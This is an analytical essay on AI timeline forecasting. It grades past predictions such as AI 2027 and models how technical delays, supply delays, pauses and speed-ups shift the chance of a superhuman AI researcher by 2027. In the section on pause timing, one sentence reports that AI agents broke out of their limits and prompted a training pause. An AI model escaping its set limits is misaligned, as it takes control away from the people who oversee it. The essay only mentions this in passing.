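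November's post, whose full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", reached that conclusion mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took the report to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR's estimate is right, the model's forecast was far too slow. Zvi thinks forecasters should have made much of this revision months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing faster progress inside their companies.

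Before 2025, the two forecasters had almost always revised their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by the end of 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, although the group had to infer the 2018 figure from his answer to a different question. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. He wrote in 2022 that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. 2025 is the only period in which either man's date moved later.

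### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 50% means that they moved half as fast. Averaged by category, the pace was roughly 65%.

Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace gives a new waiting time, and so a new date. The scenario came out at the start of April 2025 and has AI take over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to December 2027. For superintelligence, which the scenario places at about the end of 2027, the wait grows from 33 months to 51.

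| Pace compared with the scenario | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

All these dates assume a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in companies' compute and staff to slow, so they moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

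Only about three months of this delay had happened when they did the grading. At the end of 2025 the scenario was nine months old, and at 65% of its pace, real progress had covered about six of those months. The other eight months of the delay to full coding automation come from assuming that progress would stay at that pace until late 2027.

The 65% is also an average of very different measures. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, whereas the scenario predicted that a leading company would be worth that much in June.

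METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 104% of the pace in the central path of the April 2025 model from Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, but at only 66% of the pace in a faster curve that the group had published by mistake. The overall estimate also depends on the averaging method. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they considered this a worse indicator.

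The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group estimated that AI was speeding up research by only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the prediction. Revenue is better evidence than benchmarks that AI does useful work, but it doesn't show how much AI helps researchers. The 17% was low partly because the group had lowered its starting point, the estimate of how much AI was helping research in early 2025.

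In July the group added a note that the pace was more like 75%, and in August it gave a range of about 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Part of the rise may come from the choice of questions, because in August the AI Futures Project dropped some old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, where progress had been slow. The biggest miss among those left was a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, which has little to do with when AI will be able to replace programmers.

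By November, the group judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, though in February it had been one of the slowest measures. AI probably did become much more useful to researchers in those nine months, but the evidence also changed. The group made its own estimate in February, then relied on METR's figures for Anthropic alone in November.

### Todd's scoring

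Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He wrote it in October, before METR's report. He found that superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts had done better but had also expected progress to be slower than it was.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
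|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
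| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, not yet formally validated |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were more optimistic than most but still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, although on a steady curve it represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

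Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too early, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they expected in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as forecast.

The pattern is weaker outside capabilities and revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or jobs by now, and they were right. Some forecasts of capabilities in 2025 were too fast. Respondents to a survey about that year expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, and the result was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* nevertheless advised forecasters as a whole not to change their views much because of such overshooting. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

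### Amodei's forecast about code

One company leader's forecast with a specific timeline is old enough to check. In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

The six months ended in September 2025. AI's share of Anthropic's code that autumn was probably more than half, but could still have been much less than 90%. Ten months after the forecast, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, put the share at "pretty much 100%," according to Observer. If he was right, the first half of Amodei's forecast was at most about four months late at Anthropic, and the second half came true early. But Cherny runs the product he was describing, and he was speaking loosely rather than reporting a measurement.

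Amodei had also been talking about code in general. One AI company's share isn't evidence that ordinary software firms had reached 90% by then, and they almost certainly hadn't. The forecast was either slightly late or badly wrong, depending on whose code counts.

### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy, a term Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, is the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. In the best-known test, published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis when they expected to hand it in. Each student gave a realistic estimate, one that assumed everything went as well as possible, and one that assumed everything went as badly as possible.

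| Estimate | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 |
| Realistic | 33.9 |
| Worst case | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

The students took about 1.6 times as long as they had realistically expected. Only 30% of them finished by their realistic date, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. Further experiments in the same paper suggested that this happened because people made predictions by imagining how the work would go and paid little attention to how long similar work had taken them before. When the researchers told people to connect their predictions with relevant past experience, the bias disappeared. Observers who predicted how long other people would take overestimated the time.

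Todd's results resemble this pattern. The leaders, who were predicting their own companies' work, expected progress somewhat too early, while the panels watching from outside expected it too late. Multiplying Amodei's January 2026 forecast of "1–2 years" by 1.6 gives about September 2027 to April 2029. But the resemblance doesn't prove that being inside or outside the companies caused the errors. Company leaders may name early dates because investors like them, and Todd's explanation for his own slow forecasts has nothing to do with watching from outside.

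There is much less reason to correct a forecast that extends a measured trend. The students went wrong by ignoring their past delays, but a trend line already includes the usual delays, so multiplying the predicted time by 1.6 would count them twice. A thesis also depends on one student finishing every chapter, whereas several companies are working on AI, and one can succeed where another gets stuck.

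Even so, trend forecasts contain some planning. In April 2025, forecasters guessed how long AI would need to close each gap between benchmarks and real work, which is very close to what the students did. A company's schedule for its next training run or data centre is also a plan. An allowance for the planning fallacy belongs in those guesses and schedules, not in the trend itself.

### What the record can support

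The AI Futures Project's largest revisions are longer than the time left until the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved back by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. His median for AC then moved forward by about two years by August 2026. The forecasts are unstable, but we can't tell from these revisions how late AI will be, because neither milestone has arrived.

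The forecasts also depend heavily on one another. Most of them use METR's measurements, and the forecasters talk to each other and change their minds together. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when he estimated how fast AI's help to programmers was growing. Much like the group, Greenblatt became more doubtful in 2025 and then, as his analysis for Redwood Research shows, expected faster progress in 2026.

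By a standard formula, if *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasts. With an illustrative correlation of 0.8, ten forecasts are as informative as about 1.2 independent ones. The errors on Todd's questions are also correlated, because one unexpectedly fast year made many of the forecasts too slow at once.

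Changes in wording hide some slips and create others. In 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo forecast when TED-AI would arrive. For most of 2026 they gave dates for AC instead, and in November they gave them for SAR. In August the group decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay imposed by a government no longer counts as a slip. Before that, it had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention.

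The record is most useful for short forecasts. A pace of 65–90% would stretch a 12-month forecast to between 13 and 18 months, and Todd's rule would add up to a year to a leader's six-month claim. The record doesn't support adding a standard delay of several years, or even assuming that dates always slip. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had slipped by two and a half years, and a forecaster might have added the same again. But ten months later, Kokotajlo expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

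## A worked model of the chance of delay

The past record gives no standard allowance for delay, so a forecaster has to list the possible delays, guess how likely and how long each one is, and calculate their combined effect. A small spreadsheet can do this to estimate the chance, as of 1 December 2026, of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027. The inputs are all illustrative and changing them would change the forecast, but the exercise is useful because several of the results are hard to guess without doing the arithmetic.

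### The baseline

The baseline is the lognormal forecast used earlier for a near date, with a median of 9 months, a *σ* of 0.6 and a deadline 13 months away. In Excel or Google Sheets, `=NORM.S.DIST(LN((13-d)/9)/0.6, TRUE)` gives the chance of arriving by the deadline after *d* months of delay, with the number of months typed in place of `d`. If *d* is 13 or more, the chance is zero. With no delay, the chance is 73%.

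A median of nine months means 1 September 2027. That is near the middle of the range given by the methods Lifland and colleagues used in November, which runs from February 2027 to mid-2028. One of those methods extends the trend in how much more research speeds up with each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index. It gives December 2027 if staff reports of their own speed-up are accurate, or July 2027 if AI was automating almost nothing a year ago.

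This baseline gives a 96% chance of SAR by the end of 2028, which some forecasters would find too high. Zvi writes that it would be "surprising to me but not shocking" if nobody had come close by then, even with no attempt to slow down. Raising *σ* to 0.9 would lower the chance to 87%, which fits his description better.

A lognormal distribution suits a waiting time because a wait can't be negative but can be much longer than expected. The most likely arrival time here is 6.3 months. A forecaster who entered that in the spreadsheet as the median would get 89% instead of 73%, before considering any delays.

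### Three delays and eight cases

The model adds three possible delays, which are independent of each other and start at once.

| Delay | Chance | Length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 25% | 6 months | A missing research idea, or too few tasks with checkable answers |
| Supply | 10% | 9 months | Late chips or data centres, or a loss of funding |
| Deliberate pause | 30% | 12 months | A law or agreement that stops all the leading companies |

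The evidence on the technical figure is mixed. METR saw no serious bottleneck at Anthropic for the next year, but Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. New models can also disappoint. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful. The supply figure is low because companies have already contracted for much of the hardware they will use in 2027. The pause figure is deliberately high, since 15% is a more reasonable estimate even for a coordinated slowdown of three months.

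Each of the three delays either happens or doesn't, which makes eight cases. The chance of a technical delay alone, for example, is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 15.75%. That case leaves seven useful months, and the baseline gives a 33.8% chance of arrival within seven months. The case therefore adds 15.75% × 33.8%, or 5.3 percentage points, to the total chance of arrival.

| Delays that happen | Chance of the case | Useful months left | Chance of arriving in time | Points added |
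|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.25% | 13 | 73.0% | 34.5 |
| Technical | 15.75% | 7 | 33.8% | 5.3 |
| Supply | 5.25% | 4 | 8.8% | 0.5 |
| Pause | 20.25% | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| Technical and supply | 1.75% | None | 0% | 0 |
| Technical and pause | 6.75% | None | 0% | 0 |
| Supply and pause | 2.25% | None | 0% | 0 |
| All three | 0.75% | None | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 40.3 |

The chance of SAR by the end of 2027 falls from 73% to about 40%, and the median arrival date moves from early September 2027 to mid-March 2028. Most of that 40% comes from futures in which nothing goes wrong.

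A common shortcut is to subtract the average delay from the deadline. The average here is 6 months (0.25 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.3 × 12), and treating a six-month delay as certain gives a 34% chance of meeting the deadline. That is too low, because almost half of the possible futures have no delay, and a 20-month pause would do no more harm to this deadline than a 12-month one. Multiplying derailment factors, as in the forecast for 2043, would also give about 34%, because it counts only the first row and assumes that any delay means missing the deadline.

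The length of a pause affects the total only up to 12 months. The total would be 52% with a three-month pause, 47% with a six-month pause, and 40% with a pause of 12 months or more. A forecaster who cares only about 2027 therefore doesn't need to know whether a long pause would last one year or five.

### Delays that happen together

Delays are unlikely to be fully independent. A war over Taiwan could cut off chips and prompt governments to take control of AI development. A serious AI incident could lead to a pause and force researchers to spend months on security.

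Suppose the delays coincide as often as their probabilities allow. The pause still has a 30% chance, but a technical delay happens only when there is a pause, and a supply delay only when both of the others happen. There are then four cases: no delay (70%), a pause alone (5%), a pause with a technical delay (15%), and all three (10%). Only the case without delay has any real chance of meeting the deadline, so the overall chance is 0.7 × 73%, or about 51%.

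Linking the delays makes SAR by 2027 more likely because the delays then overlap more often, which leaves more futures with neither. A pause alone is enough to miss the deadline, so adding a technical delay to the same future doesn't change whether that future meets it. The delayed futures are worse, though, because more of them have both delays.

The delays could also make each other less likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can provoke regulation that changes the trajectory they predict. Governments alarmed by a forecast of fast progress may impose a pause, whereas a year of technical trouble would make a pause seem unnecessary. In the extreme case where no two delays happen together, only 35% of futures have no delay.

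| How the delays are linked | Futures with no delay | SAR by end of 2027 | SAR by end of 2028 | SAR after November 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 35% | 35% | 86% | 3% |
| Independent | 47% | 40% | 82% | 4% |
| Together as often as possible | 70% | 51% | 76% | 8% |

The order of the rows reverses between 2027 and 2028. The average delay is six months in every row, so the rows differ only in whether many futures are a little late or a few are very late. Linked delays make arrival by 2027 more likely, but they also double the chance of waiting more than three years, which a forecaster who looks only at 2027 will miss.

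The long tail also depends on adding the delays together. In practice they might overlap, since researchers could look for a missing idea while a law paused the big training runs. If only the longest delay counted, the bottom row would still give 51% by the end of 2027, but it would give 89% by the end of 2028 and only about 2% after November 2029.

### When a pause starts

So far I have assumed that any pause begins in time to block SAR. If a pause is the only delay in the model, the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 is 0.7 × 73%, or 51%. But a pause that begins in November can't delay a system that a company finished in June.

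A hazard rate allows for this. If a pause is equally likely to begin in any month, given that it hasn't begun already, the chance of avoiding it for *t* months is e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the monthly rate. For a 30% chance of a pause within 13 months, *λ* is −ln(0.7)/13, or about 2.7% a month.

In the spreadsheet, this takes one row for each month. The row for month *k* multiplies the baseline chance that SAR arrives in that month, F(*k*) − F(*k* − 1), by the chance that no pause has begun by mid-month, e^(−*λ*(*k* − 0.5)). In month 6 the two numbers are 8.6% and 0.86, and in month 13 they are 4.6% and 0.71. The 13 products add up to about 60%.

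The pause is as likely as before, but it lowers the chance of SAR arriving by the deadline by 13 percentage points instead of 22. In futures where SAR would arrive by the deadline, it arrives after seven and a half months on average, so the risk of a pause applies for only about that long instead of 13 months. With the technical and supply delays included again, the overall chance is 46% instead of 40%.

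This result assumes that the risk of a pause depends on the date. If it depends on AI capability instead, a pause can also delay SAR in futures where it would have arrived early. Suppose that in 30% of futures, governments become frightened of AI and impose a pause when two-thirds of the wait for SAR is over. If SAR was nine months away, the pause begins after six months, and if it was three months away, after two. Nearly every such pause prevents the forecast from coming true, and the estimate returns to 51%.

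The pauses of 2026 support the second view more than the first. OpenAI paused because its agents broke out of their limits, which weaker agents could not have done. But Anthropic's delay in November followed no particular incident, and lawmakers act on their own timetable regardless of what AI can do. A figure between 51% and 60% is therefore reasonable for this part of the model.

### Estimating the hazard from a few pauses

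The simplest estimate of a hazard rate is the number of events divided by the time over which they could have happened. OpenAI and Anthropic held back training four times between them in the first 11 months of 2026, which gives 0.36 a month.

This count has two problems. Three of the stops came between July and September, during a single run of security incidents. If those three count as one episode and Anthropic's November delay as another, the rate is only 0.18 a month. The rate also depends on the period chosen. Counting from July, when the incidents started, would more than double it, but a count that begins with the first event will almost always be too high.

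None of these stops resembled the pause in the model, which lasts a year and covers every leading company. If episodes continue at the rate of two in 11 months, we would expect about 2.4 more by the end of 2027. For a 30% chance of a year-long general pause, roughly 15% of episodes would have to become one. That 15% is a guess, because no episode has done so yet.

The number of episodes is also very uncertain. If episodes happen independently at a constant rate and we observe *n* of them, the 95% range for the expected number runs from `=CHISQ.INV(0.025,2*n)/2` to `=CHISQ.INV(0.975,2*n+2)/2`. For two episodes, that is 0.24 to 7.2.

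| Assumption about short pauses in January–November 2026 | Chance of a year-long pause beginning by end of 2027 | SAR by end of 2027, with no other delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range for two episodes | 4% | 71% |
| Two episodes | 30% | 60% |
| Four separate events | 51% | 49% |
| High end of the range for two episodes | 72% | 36% |

All four rows use the same guess, that 15% of episodes grow into a long pause, so the real uncertainty is wider than the rows show. The choice between counting related stops as two events or four alone changes the forecast by 11 points.

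Counting the long pauses directly doesn't help much, because there had been none in the 48 months since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By a statistical rule of thumb for periods with no events, the rate could still be as high as three divided by the length of the period. Here that is one pause every 16 months, or up to a 56% chance of a pause in the next 13 months. Counting the zero as half an event, a common compromise, gives a 13% chance.

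Even this longer record may be a poor guide, because it mostly comes from years when few people in the industry wanted to stop. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes Christiano as a current OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity. A hazard estimate for 2027 has to include some judgement about how much such calls will change what companies and governments do.

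### A chance that progress speeds up

A model that includes only delays can only move a forecast later. But AI might also improve faster than the baseline assumes if each model helps build the next one sooner, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the whole remaining wait is half as long as in the baseline. In that case, the chance of arrival within 13 months equals the baseline chance of arrival within 26 months, which is 96%. With no delays in the model, the overall chance of arrival within 13 months is 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 96%, or about 78%.

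A 20% chance that progress doubles in speed therefore raises the probability that SAR arrives by the deadline by only five percentage points, while a 20% chance that the wait doubles would lower it by almost nine. The effects differ because the deadline is four months after the median, so SAR already arrives in time in 73% of futures. Faster progress can change the outcome only in the other 27%, whereas slower progress could push SAR past the deadline in any of the 73%.

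| Deadline | Baseline | With a 20% chance that the wait halves | With a 20% chance that it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (end of May 2027) | 25% | 34% | 21% |
| 9 months (end of August 2027) | 50% | 58% | 42% |
| 13 months (end of 2027) | 73% | 78% | 64% |

At a six-month deadline, speed-ups have a larger effect than delays, and at the median the two effects are equal. Speed-ups therefore deserve most attention from people who think SAR will probably come after the date they are asking about. With all three delays in the model, SAR by the end of 2027 is less likely than not, and the same chance of a speed-up raises its probability from 40% to 44%.

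The chance of a further doubling depends partly on how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI explains as much of it as METR thinks. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

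He also tests the staff's reports of being 12 times as productive. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's compute. On the same assumptions, those answers imply that each researcher works only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

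Tadepalli's objection weakens the case for a further doubling, but his figures don't fully replace METR's. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives about 1.4, well below METR's main estimate of 1.9. METR also got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The survey comes from a different company, and Tadepalli expects the true effect of AI to be somewhat larger than the survey implies.

His doubts apply to the baseline as well as the 20%. If the median of nine months assumes progress continues at 1.9 times its old rate, the remaining work would take about 17 months at the old rate. At 1.3 times the old rate, the low end of what would not surprise METR, it would take 13 months, and the chance would fall from 73% to 49%. At 3 times the old rate, it would take under six months, and the chance would rise to 92%.

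### If nothing has arrived by June

A forecast should change even when nothing happens. If SAR hasn't arrived by 1 June 2027, the early part of the distribution is gone, and the rest has to be scaled up to fill the whole:

(F(13) − F(6)) / (1 − F(6)) = (73% − 25%) / 75% = 64%.

The fall from 73% to 64% is small because the baseline chance of powerful AI arriving before June was low. After June the chance drops quickly. The table compares the baseline with two versions of the model. In one, a pause could begin in any month, but none has so far. The other includes all three delays from the start, and the forecaster can't tell which have happened.

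| Date, with no SAR so far | Baseline | Possible pause, none so far | Three delays, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 73% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 March 2027 | 72% | 64% | 39% |
| 1 June 2027 | 64% | 59% | 32% |
| 1 September 2027 | 46% | 44% | 21% |
| 1 December 2027 | 15% | 14% | 6% |

In the middle column, the chance rises at first. SAR was unlikely to arrive before March anyway, so its absence barely lowers the chance, while three months without a pause raises it. By June the chance has fallen almost back to where it started. A forecaster who only lowers the estimate as time passes is ignoring the risks of delay that have also passed.

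The last column falls faster because silence is also evidence of a hidden delay. In reality, though, everyone would notice a year-long pause, and a severe chip shortage would be hard to miss, while a technical delay can stay hidden inside a company. If there has been no pause or shortage by June, the chance that a technical delay is under way rises from 25% to 31%, and the chance of SAR by the end of the year is 55%.

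Evidence about capabilities should change a forecast more than the passage of time does. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking longer timelines if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either happens by June, it could easily more than offset the nine points the baseline loses through waiting.

The same arithmetic shows how much a missed date should damage a forecaster's reputation. In *AI #194*, Zvi warns that some people will call everyone who thought 2027 possible "discredited" if the year ends without powerful AI. He thinks they should lose some credibility, about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, when he gave Donald Trump a better chance than others did. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, and the first gave SAR a 73% chance by the end of 2027 while the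 second gave it 10%. If it doesn't arrive, trust in the first should fall from 50% to 23% (27/(27 + 90)). If the first had said 40%, trust in them should fall only to 40%. If the 73% was conditional on no deliberate slowdown, a miss after a long pause is almost no evidence against it.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the model with three independent delays, which gives a 40% chance of delay. The ranges are judgements about what a reasonable person might believe, and widening an input's range would move it up the table.

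| Input | Range | SAR by end of 2027 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline median | 6 to 18 months | 53% to 15% | 38 points |
| Chance of a pause | 10% to 50% | 52% to 29% | 23 points |
| Link between delays | Together as often as possible, to never together | 51% to 35% | 16 points |
| Length of a pause | 3 to 12 months | 52% to 40% | 12 points |
| Chance of a technical delay | 10% to 50% | 44% to 34% | 10 points |
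| Chance that the wait halves | 40% to none | 48% to 40% | 8 points |
| Start of a pause | Any month, or at once | 46% to 40% | 6 points |
| Chance of a supply delay | 5% to 20% | 42% to 36% | 6 points |
| Spread of the baseline (*σ*) | 0.4 to 0.9 | 43% to 38% | 5 points |

The baseline median matters more than any of the delays, and it is unstable. In August, Kokotajlo's median for SAR was the end of 2028, 25 months after 1 December. With that median and the same *σ*, the baseline gives a 14% chance by the end of 2027, before any delay. His revision between August and November therefore changed the forecast more than all three delays combined. Sarma and colleagues rate specific date predictions "low" for robustness, partly because they are so sensitive to their inputs.

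The list would look different for a deadline at the end of 2028. A single six-month technical delay would matter little, lowering the baseline only from 96% to 89%, but a 12-month pause would still lower it to 73%.

The spread comes last partly by coincidence. A wider spread makes arrival within 13 months less likely but arrival within seven months more likely, so a higher probability in the futures with a technical delay offsets part of the drop in the others.

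### Counting a delay twice

The model's 40% holds only if its 73% baseline is the probability with none of the three delays. Few published forecasts give that probability. A trend already reflects setbacks from the years it covers, and an all-things-considered forecast is supposed to account for every possible delay. Which delays to add therefore depends on where the baseline came from.

| What the 73% already includes | Delays still to add | SAR by end of 2027 |
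|---|---|---|
| No delays | All three | 40% |
| Technical setbacks | Supply and pause | 47% |
| Everything except a deliberate pause | Pause | 51% |
| Everything | None | 73% |

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues is closest to the third row because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Adding all three delays to such a forecast would give 40%. The correct figure would be 51%, or up to 60% if a pause could begin in any month.

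The same evidence can also enter the model through two inputs. Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. A forecaster could account for this by keeping the technical delay in the model, which lowers the probability from 73% to 63%, or by dropping that delay and raising the baseline median from 9 months to 10.6, which has the same effect. Keeping the delay and also raising the median counts Naam's evidence twice and lowers the probability to 53%.

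If the baseline already includes a technical delay, showing that delay separately requires removing it from the baseline first. With a delay-free median of about 7.5 months, adding a 25% chance of a six-month delay brings the overall chance back to 73%. The spreadsheet can then show that ruling out the delay would raise the chance to 82%.

Speed-ups can also be counted twice. Lifland and colleagues selected runs of their model that matched METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, and those runs already include AI speeding up its own development further. Adding a 20% chance of a doubling because METR found that progress had doubled would count that finding twice. The extra 20% would be justified only by evidence that progress will be faster than in those runs.
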